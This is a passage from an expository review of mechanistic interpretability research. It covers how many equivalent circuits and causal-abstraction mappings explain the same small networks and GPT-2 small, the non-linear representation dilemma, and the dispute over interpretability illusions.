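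Training the network on more gates had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks on one to six gates at once, with a separate output for each gate and shared hidden neurons. They expected the network to use its neurons more efficiently and rely on a smaller part of itself for each gate. The number of readings fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

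It is hard to say which effect would be larger in a language model, which is far wider than these networks and performs far more tasks. The experiments varied width and the number of tasks separately, so they don't measure their combined effect.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined when equivalent circuits arise. It also used small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and also found that larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was another strong predictor of their number. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, with more and more redundant circuits.

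That last result makes a large count harder to interpret. If a hundred circuits are all versions of one pathway, a researcher who found any of them would learn much the same thing about the network. The easiest tasks may therefore produce the largest counts without producing the most disagreement about mechanism. The result also fits the experiment with several gates, since both suggest that a network has fewer alternative circuits when it has more to compute.

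The workshop paper tested two ways of training a network to have fewer alternative circuits. L1 regularisation penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Orthogonalisation pushes the weights of different neurons to point in different directions, so the neurons duplicate one another less. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so a developer could not rely on either to produce a network with one circuit.

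### Training, noise and random networks

Longer training did not remove the extra circuits. Training stops when the error is low but not zero, so Méloux and colleagues tested whether the extra explanations came from networks that hadn't quite finished learning their gate. They stopped training at different values of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from 0.1 down to 0.000001. Networks stopped at 0.1 had significantly fewer circuits, and fewer readings per circuit, than those trained further. At lower losses, both numbers stayed about the same.

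Training with noise left fewer circuits but more readings, so whether noise helps depends on which is counted. When Méloux and colleagues added small random amounts to the inputs during training, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6. However, the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Fewer circuits may have survived because a network trained with noise must give the right answer over a range of inputs, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

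Méloux and colleagues also trained another 100 networks on data in which some of the four possible inputs appeared more often than others. The more uneven the mix, the more circuits the program found and the fewer readings each circuit had. Only the direction of this result is reliable, because the straight line they fitted to the data gives about −96 circuits when all four inputs are equally common, which is impossible.

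An untrained network with random weights will occasionally compute a logic gate by chance. Méloux and colleagues found that such networks also had several explanations that passed their tests. The random network does compute the gate and the circuit does reproduce it, so these explanations are not false. But because untrained networks also have such explanations, a researcher who finds a neat arrangement of gates in a trained network can't take it as evidence that training built that arrangement.

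### A classifier for handwritten digits

Computing logic gates is an unusually simple task, so Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and a single output. It has 117,141 edges, so no computer could test every circuit in it.

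To get around this, they cut the network at the first of its three-neuron layers. The part after the cut has only 21 edges. They ran the training images through the earlier part and recorded its three output values. They then searched the later part exhaustively, using those values as inputs, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues extend the result to the full network. If the earlier part contains a valid circuit, meaning one that passes on the same three values as before, then any of the 3,209 circuits can continue it, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier part contains no valid circuit, they conclude that the full network has none either.

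The first half of this argument is sound, and its condition is easy to meet. The earlier part always contains at least one valid circuit, because the whole of it reproduces its own outputs exactly. The second half does not follow, because a pruned version of the earlier part could pass on slightly different values and still lead to the right final answer. This doesn't affect the figure of 3,209, which depends only on the first half.

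The figure shows that a network of more than 100,000 edges, trained on images, can have thousands of valid circuits. However, the circuits that the argument guarantees may all share the same 117,120 edges before the cut and differ only in the last 21. They could all give the same explanation of how the network detects the shape of a digit and differ only in how it combines three numbers at the end. The exhaustive search could not cover the edges before the cut, so it leaves open whether there are also thousands of ways to do that part of the computation.

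### Inputs outside the training data

XOR has only four inputs, so many circuits may agree on all four and still behave differently on other inputs. The group that repeated the XOR experiment tested whether such inputs would distinguish the candidate circuits. They trained their main network on inputs with added noise, then compared its top two circuits with the full network.

The researchers first slightly disturbed the four usual inputs. All the circuits started to disagree with the full network, but none was clearly the best match. On inputs near (0, 0), one circuit's raw output seemed to follow the network's more closely, but the other circuit matched the network's final answers more often. The researchers then multiplied the inputs to move further away, for example replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1. This did not separate the two circuits either.

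The differences between circuits were larger in a second network, trained with almost no noise, but one circuit did better when the inputs were noisy and another did better when the inputs were multiplied. Under noise, some circuits gave more correct answers than the full network, which counts against them as explanations of that network.

The two networks differ in how much training constrained their outputs. Training on four exact points leaves a network's outputs elsewhere almost unconstrained, while training on noisy points forces it to give sensible answers in the surrounding region. In the second network, the circuits behaved very differently away from the four inputs, and a test on those inputs alone detected none of the differences. Because their evidence comes from two small networks, the researchers tentatively suggest that such tests are informative only when the full network has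 learned the task well beyond its training examples.

Interventions inside the main network helped more. When the researchers changed neurons that the circuit and the full network share, using values from the normal range, one of the two leading circuits predicted the full network's response slightly better than the other. Extreme values in these neurons didn't help, because the neurons' outputs level off at high and low inputs, so nearly all the circuits passed. Extreme values in neurons outside the circuits did change the full network's output, but neither circuit predicted the change.

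Copying internal states between runs on different inputs separated the circuits most clearly. Several circuits got perfect scores when the researchers copied the states of the circuit's own neurons. The researchers also copied the states of everything outside the circuit, to test whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer without it. On that test a single set of neurons scored highest, the same set that had done slightly better under interventions.

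That set of neurons still had several versions with different edges and the same score, some of which did not contain one another.

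## Matching a proposed algorithm to a network's internal states

The searches described so far locate a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Researchers can also start with an algorithm that would solve the task, then look for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues call this "what-then-where". The 85 perfect XOR circuits only had to give the right outputs, but in an algorithm-first search the network must also respond as the algorithm predicts when an experimenter changes its internal states partway through a run.

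### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and this correspondence holds under intervention. Changing a state in the network must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

The usual way to test whether a proposed algorithm matches a network's internal states is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a source and a base. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records one internal state, then runs it on the base, replacing the same state with the recorded one. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output.

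Consider an algorithm for XOR with two intermediate variables:

u = A OR B

v = NOT (A AND B)

output = u AND v

Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 1), and swap u:

| Run | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with u from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is 0 for both inputs, but the algorithm outputs 1 after the swap. If a neuron in a trained network holds u, copying its activation from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) should therefore make the network output 1. In another XOR algorithm, (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), both intermediate variables are 0 on both inputs, so swapping either one leaves the output at 0. The same neuron therefore can't pass the swap test for both u and one of those variables.

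Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs)

XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. In four of these pairs, the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the comparison is the ordinary output test. The other 12 pairs add further tests, so a perfect IIA is a stricter requirement than a perfect match of outputs.

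A score below 100% is harder to interpret, because even a neuron with no connection to the output would match the algorithm's predictions for u in 11 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 69%.

### Several algorithms in one network

Méloux and colleagues listed candidate algorithms by building formulas from AND, OR and negation, no deeper than a network with two hidden layers could compute. They found 56 that compute XOR. In the network with 85 perfect circuits, they tested only two of these formulas, trying different groups of neurons as the location of each variable. They counted a mapping as perfect if its IIA was 100%, and kept only minimal mappings, dropping any that another mapping already covered. This left 159 mappings, with some for each algorithm, so the network matched both algorithms and matched at least one of them in 80 or more ways.

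For a second XOR network, they tested all 56 formulas and published the results. Four formulas fitted, with 12 mappings between them. Here too, two of the formulas differ only in which activation level counts as 1. One combines "A OR B" with "NOT (A AND B)", and the other uses the negations of both in the same neurons. The remaining two formulas are related in the same way, which leaves two algorithms and six placements. The shorter algorithm goes straight from the two gates to the answer. The longer one computes XOR in the second hidden layer and then combines it with "A OR B", which can't change the result.

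So the disagreement in this network is small, partly because of the intervention test. The circuit-first search found more than 100,000 interpretations of the same network, though the two searches cover different explanations. In the standard set-up, the algorithm-first search found an average of about ten mappings per network, spread over an average of 2.7 algorithms.

Even with interventions, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Among networks with at least one, the median number rose from 8 in those with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in those with five. Noise during training made no significant difference. Training to a very low loss reduced the number of algorithms modestly but didn't change the number of mappings per algorithm.

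### Variables spread over many neurons

These mappings assigned each variable to whole neurons. Larger networks often spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities, so a search over whole neurons can miss a variable. Researchers therefore add an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They apply the map, swap one or more of the new coordinates between two runs, and reverse the map before the network continues.

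The map can be the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are. It can also be linear, typically a rotation, so that each new coordinate is a direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a rotation with a high IIA. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

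- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
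- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues defend the second assumption by proving that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding error. The third assumption can fail in language models, though they cite evidence that it rarely does.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can arise from the inputs and permitted swaps, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so a map can give every pattern its own value in every coordinate. The value of any one coordinate then identifies the whole pattern and hence the input, so one can use it to look up the value of any variable.

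The map must also produce the right outputs after a swap, which mixes coordinates from different runs. When no ordinary run produces the mixture, the map can send it to any unused activation pattern that makes the network output what the algorithm would output from those coordinates. Uncountably many activation patterns give that output. In the XOR example, the map would send "u from (1, 1), everything else from (0, 0)" to some pattern for which the network outputs 1.

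The map itself therefore performs the algorithm's computation. The network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce every answer, so a perfect IIA with such a map gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. In their first task, a small multilayer perceptron receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. On a perceptron with random weights, their most complex map reached an IIA above 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

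One algorithm copies the first vector and does the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even on the trained perceptron. When trained on 1,280,000 examples, the map could not exceed 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them, which suggests that it had memorised them. The maps in the proof can be too complicated for a network of practical size to learn.

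The researchers then studied indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The test compares only the two names, so guessing would again score about 50%. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to 100% for all four sizes before any training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint.

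The training and test sets contained different sentences but overlapping names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, the maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore showed that the maps for the untrained model depended on names in the training set, which testing on new sentences had not shown.

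New inputs don't always help, as an experiment with two ways of computing the same condition showed. Write P, Q and R for three statements, each of which says that two vectors are equal. The condition is

(P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) = Q AND (P OR R)

"(P AND Q) OR (Q AND R)" is equivalent to "Q AND (P OR R)", but the first form computes two ANDs first, while the second computes Q and "P OR R" first. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the two ANDs in its second layer and another to hold Q and "P OR R" there, so they knew, unusually, which algorithm each network was supposed to use. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms perfect or nearly perfect scores in both networks. The test inputs were new, because all inputs were random vectors, and the maps generalised to them even for the algorithm that the network had not been trained to use.

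### What linear maps restore

Linear maps did separate the two algorithms. In the network trained on the left side of the equation, the correct algorithm had a perfect IIA in the second layer, and the other had about 75%. In the network trained on the right side, the correct algorithm again had a perfect IIA, and the other had about 65%. With linear maps, IIA also rose along with the accuracy of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

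Using a linear map relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode each feature along a direction or in a space spanned by several directions. If a network encodes a variable in some other way, a linear map will miss it, and the low score will look like evidence against the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, including a study of recurrent networks that store sequences. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they cannot justify this formally. In some cases the linear map's IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task itself.

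Requiring the mapping to be linear does not make it unique either. Méloux and colleagues used only mappings to whole neurons, which is a stricter requirement, and usually found several for a single network.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about linear maps two years before the theorem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined interventions that swap the activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. They argued that such a swap can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example has three hidden units:

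h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3 = x

The signal seems to go through h3. The unit h1 is causally disconnected from the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5. Swapping h3 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1) instead, and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Because this direction includes both h1 and h2, the swap adds part of the inputs' difference in h1 to h2, which affects the output.

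A direction (a, b, c) of length 1 gives a perfect result whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1. Infinitely many directions satisfy this equation, and a score based on swaps can't distinguish between them.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the circuit for indirect object identification, the S-inhibition heads pass information about the position of the repeated name to the name mover heads. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal there, and also in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would remove the preference entirely:

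| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, so DAS can find a direction that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This result is hard to explain if the direction reflects something the block learned.

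They concede that calling a direction illusory assumes that a true explanation exists, and nobody knows how to define one. The MLP block might contain two signals that normally cancel, and swapping one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. They also concede that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, since rotating the axes makes the mixed direction the faithful one.

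Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that accurately describes the network can have a disconnected part. They applied the check for such parts to h3, the direction everyone accepts. When they removed h3's disconnected part, the swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of 1.8 and kept only 20% of its effect.

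The 20% figure depends on whether one restores the remaining vector's length. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap for a direction of length 1. Restoring the length brings the output back to 5, so h3 passes, but the mixed direction then passes too. Without restoring the length, the mixed direction gives 2.6 and keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. Either way, the check doesn't single out h3 in the three-unit network, which supports the objection even though the 20% figure doesn't.

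Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Swaps in MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of answers, whereas they had reached an IIA of about 85% in another language model. They read the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share one signal, so a component whose swap removes almost half the preference matters even if the swap seldom flips the answer. The low flip rate makes the MLP direction a poor candidate by the usual standard of IIA, but this objection doesn't apply to the three-unit network, where both directions score perfectly.

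Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common and that the three-unit network has more than one valid abstraction. They compare the network to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Both sides accept that several directions can pass the same intervention test, but Makelov and colleagues want further evidence that the model uses a direction in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues think a direction that works only under intervention is still a fact about the network worth discovering.

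## Nearly separate circuits for one task in GPT-2

Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in their XOR network, but GPT-2 small has far too many edges for that. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a search program repeatedly and penalised it for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to end a sentence with the name that has occurred only once, they found two circuits that get every test prompt right and share only 96 edges. They take this as evidence against the assumption that each task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis.

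### A search that penalises reuse

The search builds on DiscoGP, the program by Yu and colleagues that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Each edge e has an adjustable number l(e), and a function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the program is to keep the edge. Training reduces a weighted total of four losses:

L = L_fidelity + λs · L_sparsity + λc · L_complete + λo · L_overlap

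L_fidelity falls as the circuit gives more probability to the full model's answer. L_sparsity is the average of σ over all the edges in the network, so it falls as the circuit shrinks. L_complete falls as the complement, which is everything outside the circuit, divides its probability more evenly between the possible answers. Chen and colleagues added the last term:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l(e)), summed over the edges e of earlier circuits

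Here |E| is the number of edges in the network. L_sparsity has the same form, so keeping a fresh edge adds λs/|E| to the total loss, and keeping a used one adds (λs + λo)/|E|. The program can still reuse an edge if doing so lowers the other losses enough to offset the larger penalty.

Chen and colleagues test a circuit by setting every edge outside it to zero. They call the circuit a sheaf if it still works.

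### Overlap compared with chance

The two IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Together they use 2,351 different edges, so the 96 shared ones give an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to the overlap expected by chance. If someone drew two circuits of these sizes at random from the network's 32,491 edges, the expected number of shared edges would be

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

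which is an overlap of 1.9%. The real circuits share about twice as many. The standard deviation of the random count is about 6.5, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations above it. A fairer baseline would draw more edges from the layers that the search favours, which would probably raise the chance figure. But the excess also has a pattern, since the circuits agree more in the early layers and share very few edges in the middle and late ones.

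Low overlap of this kind depends on the penalty. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, two IOI circuits shared 292 edges, where chance would give about 27. The same holds for the other tasks they tried, which include agreement in grammar and completing Python documentation:

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap from new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
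| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

The 4.1% pair also appears to have the least overlap of any pair found for IOI. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits overlapped by 12.9%.

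All 20 circuits in that series were accurate, scoring at least 98.8%, but only 11 edges appeared in every one, compared with 20 without the penalty. Chen and colleagues argue that the runs would converge on a common core if the task had one, whereas the shared part keeps shrinking. However, the number of edges common to every circuit can never increase as circuits are added, so the shrinking alone is weak evidence against a common core. Three random circuits of this size would be expected to share less than one edge, but the first three real ones shared 105, and all 20 shared 11. The real circuits also kept using the same region of the network, covering 7,382 different edges between them, while 20 random circuits would cover about 14,300.

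Circuits with different edges can still connect mostly the same components. Circuits A and B share 64% of their components, by the measure used for edges. This is weak evidence that they work alike, because each uses roughly 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found component overlaps of 62% to 100% even between circuits for different tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models, and one search method returned identical components for IOI and Boolean logic.

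Chen and colleagues repeated the 20 runs on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The circuits again shared few edges (39 for IOI), but their average accuracy was only about 80%, so the GPT-2 results are stronger evidence.

### What the circuits had to match

A score of 100% means only that the circuit always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, regardless of the margin or the probabilities of other words. Chen and colleagues also kept only prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly. An explanation of the model should account for its mistakes too, and two circuits that agree on every prompt the model gets right might differ on the ones it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also judges answers by comparing the two names, but it keeps the prompts the model gets wrong, which make up 463 of its 42,584 training prompts.

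Yu and colleagues favour zero ablation as the stricter test. They measured how similar the usual substitutes are to the signals they replace. On IOI, signals from a corrupted prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This doesn't prove that such substitutes make the test too lenient, because the small difference could still contain all the relevant information about the names.

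Non-uniqueness doesn't depend on zeros, though. Chen and colleagues also used the edge-pruning program of Bhaskar and colleagues, which fills gaps with signals from a corrupted prompt. They trained it once with a loss that rewards only the right answer and once with the KL divergence, which compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary:

| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between runs | Edges in every run | Average size | Accuracy |
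|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Python documentation, right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Python documentation, KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

Requiring a match on the full distribution raised the lowest IOI overlap more than fivefold. The circuits' larger size can't explain the increase, because chance overlap at these sizes is below 1% for both IOI losses. Chen and colleagues think the agreement is superficial, because the KL divergence makes the program keep edges that matter for the rest of the vocabulary, and every run keeps the same ones. They may be partly right, but the full distribution also includes how strongly the model prefers "Mary". That strength is part of the behaviour a circuit is supposed to explain, and a circuit trained only to get the answer right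 need not reproduce it. A loss that matched the probabilities of just the two names would help separate these explanations. Even with the KL divergence, two runs with an overlap of 0.340 differ in most of their edges.

ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order of attention heads within a layer, as it did in the toy transformer with two interchangeable heads. When it replaced the signals on removed edges with signals from a corrupted prompt, 174 of the 608 edges found in any circuit were in all of them. When it used zeros instead, 302 of 6,951 were. These circuits were less accurate, averaging 90.75% and 87.5% respectively. Edge attribution patching also returned different edges when only the names in the prompts changed, but its circuits did relatively poorly on the task, so their disagreement is weaker evidence about GPT-2.

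### Why the complement fails

Circuits A and B both pass the low-compute completeness test, which requires a circuit's complement to do badly. A's complement scores 46.2% and B's scores 45.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The low score for A's complement is puzzling because it contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, plus about 30,000 others, and B works perfectly alone.

One possible explanation is that B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A. This would have to be true if adding edges could never break a working circuit, because the part of B outside A lies within A's complement, which fails, so that part would fail too. With zero ablation, however, extra edges can do harm, so interference is also possible. The 30,000 other edges carry signals that A's edges normally help to balance, and without A those signals might overwhelm what B contributes.

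Two experiments would settle whether losing the shared edges causes the failure: running B without the 96 shared edges and with nothing added, and running all of B together with the 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit. Chen and colleagues report something close to the first. They identified three edges that their IOI circuits rely on, and removing them reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. If A and B both contain these three edges, as seems likely, then losing the shared edges is enough to explain the failure.

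There is also evidence of interference. Removing the same three edges from the full network lowers its accuracy to 31.2%. The prompts are an equal mix of two name orders, so a network that had only lost track of which name was repeated should score about 50%. This network instead chooses the repeated name more than two thirds of the time, so some of the remaining edges must push it toward the wrong answer. The small circuits fall only to chance without the three edges, which suggests that much of this push comes from edges outside those circuits.

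The training objective makes the complement scores harder to interpret. L_complete rewards the program for including any edge whose removal brings the rest of the network closer to an even split, whether or not the circuit needs that edge for its own computation. A complement score near 50% is therefore partly a result of the objective. Such scores also mean that removing either A or B stops GPT-2 small from doing the task, whereas removing one pathway of the hand-built OR network left the other working.

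### A circuit of three edges

Although the circuits share few edges, those edges account for much of their accuracy. Chen and colleagues took the edges common to many circuits and kept those on a path from input to output. With only 11 edges left, accuracy was still above 90%. A typical circuit in the series has over 900 edges, so most of them together add less than ten percentage points on the two-name test. The circuits may therefore differ mainly in edges that hardly matter. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues say that the extra edges may be noise and that the common ones may be "essentially indispensable".

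Eleven edges have only 2,048 subsets, few enough to test them all. The smallest that still did the task reasonably well had three edges and scored 86.7%. They form a single chain:

input → MLP block 0 → value of head 7 in layer 10 → output

This circuit's attention head receives no input through its query or key, which determine where it attends, so it must attend equally to every position. MLP block 0 works on one position at a time. The circuit's output therefore depends on which words occur and how often, and depends on their order only through the position information in the initial token vectors. The wrong name occurs twice and the right name once, so a head that lowered the score of every word it attended to would lower the wrong name's score more, leaving the right name with the higher score.

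That is probably how the three-edge circuit works, because Wang and colleagues had already classed this head as one that, in the full network, attends to the correct name and lowers that name's score. If so, the circuit produces its answers by using the head in a way the full network does not, and a test of outputs alone can't detect the difference.

Chen and colleagues then removed these edges from the full network, leaving all the others in place:

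| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP block 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP block 0 → head | 99.9% |
| Head → output | 99.8% |
| First and second | 31.3% |
| First and third | 31.4% |
| Second and third | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The table supports that, but it also shows that removing any two of these edges, out of 32,491, ruins the behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that many independent mechanisms perform the task.

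It is odd that removing two edges does so much more damage than removing one. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so removing a second should make little further difference to that chain. Once the head's edge to the output is gone, the head can affect the answer only through the few components that come after it, yet also removing its input from MLP block 0 lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Each edge does have effects outside the chain, since MLP block 0 feeds many other components, and these effects might combine unexpectedly. But they would have to produce almost the same result for all three pairs. The measurement needs repeating before anyone bases a theory of redundancy on it.

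### Splitting the task by name order

On the full IOI task, the three edges together look indispensable. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all of them, the search could not find a circuit with accuracy above 80%. They then split the task into its two templates. In BABA prompts, the person who gives or says something is named first, as in "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to". In ABBA prompts, that person is named second. For each template alone, the search found a circuit that worked well with fewer than 3.5% of the network's edges and none of the three. The complements scored 48.0% and 49.2%. Chen and colleagues infer that the core seemed essential only because they had treated IOI as one task.

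Splitting the task also makes it easier. The answer is always the second name in BABA prompts and the first name in ABBA prompts, so a circuit for one template can get a perfect score by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated. The experiment shows that GPT-2 small can pick out a name by position without the three edges, but not that it can work out which name to pick without them.

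However, there are reasons to think the split reflects something in the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working back from the answer to find which signals made each attention head attend where it did. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also treats ABBA and BABA as separate data sets, and it gives every component its own copy at each token position, which increases GPT-2 small's graph to about 590,000 edges. If the model handles the two orders differently, a circuit for the combined task may be a union of two mechanisms, and some of the variety among the 20 circuits may come from different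 ways of covering both.

### A theorem about colliding sums

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the network's output on a given prompt, whatever other edges are present. A circuit's output is then a constant plus the sum of its edges' contributions, so two circuits with equal sums give equal outputs. Since a network has a huge number of circuits, some of their sums should be nearly equal.

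Take four edges and let each number be an edge's contribution to the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, with the constant set to zero:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 |
| b | 4 | −2 |
| c | 2 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 2 |

On the first prompt, {a, d} and {b, c} both total 6, so two circuits with no edge in common have the same output. On the second prompt, {a, d} totals 5 and {b, c} totals −1, so the second circuit gives the wrong name. Two circuits can easily match on one prompt, but each further prompt adds another equation that they have to satisfy.

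The proof turns this into a counting argument. Let s be the number of edges in a circuit, B the largest contribution an edge can make in either direction, and D the number of outputs to match, which is the number of prompts times the number of logits or logit differences compared on each. Every sum lies between −sB and sB. If we divide that range into bins of width δ, the number of possible combinations of bins is at most

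K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K circuits of size s, at least two must fall in the same combination, and their outputs differ by at most δ everywhere.

For example, 20 edges have 184,756 subsets of size 10. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, one prompt and one logit difference give 2,001 bins, so some bin must contain at least 93 circuits. Two prompts give about four million combinations of bins, more than the number of circuits, so it is no longer guaranteed that any two circuits share a combination.

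Even for one prompt, the 93 circuits could all be near copies, because any circuit of 10 edges shares nine of them with 100 other circuits. To guarantee low overlap, Chen and colleagues add the stronger condition that the average number of circuits per bin must exceed the number of circuits that overlap heavily with any given one. The toy example doesn't meet this condition for any useful level of overlap.

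The proof counts a network's component outputs, of which GPT-2 small has 156, instead of its individual connections. These outputs have at most about 6 × 10^45 subsets of any one size, enough to guarantee a collision on about ten prompts with the same B and δ. Applying the count to circuits of 1,000 edges, chosen from all 32,491, would extend the guarantee to about 365 prompts. Yu and colleagues used 1,280 prompts for each IOI evaluation. Covering that many would require larger circuits, a looser tolerance, or contributions that rise and fall together across prompts, so that matching on a few prompts nearly ensures matching on the rest. The last is plausible for sentences built from a handful of templates, but someone would have to measure it in the network.

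The count also helps explain why the KL divergence made circuits agree more. Comparing two names yields one number per prompt, but matching the logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary makes D so large that the counting argument guarantees nothing, even for a single prompt.

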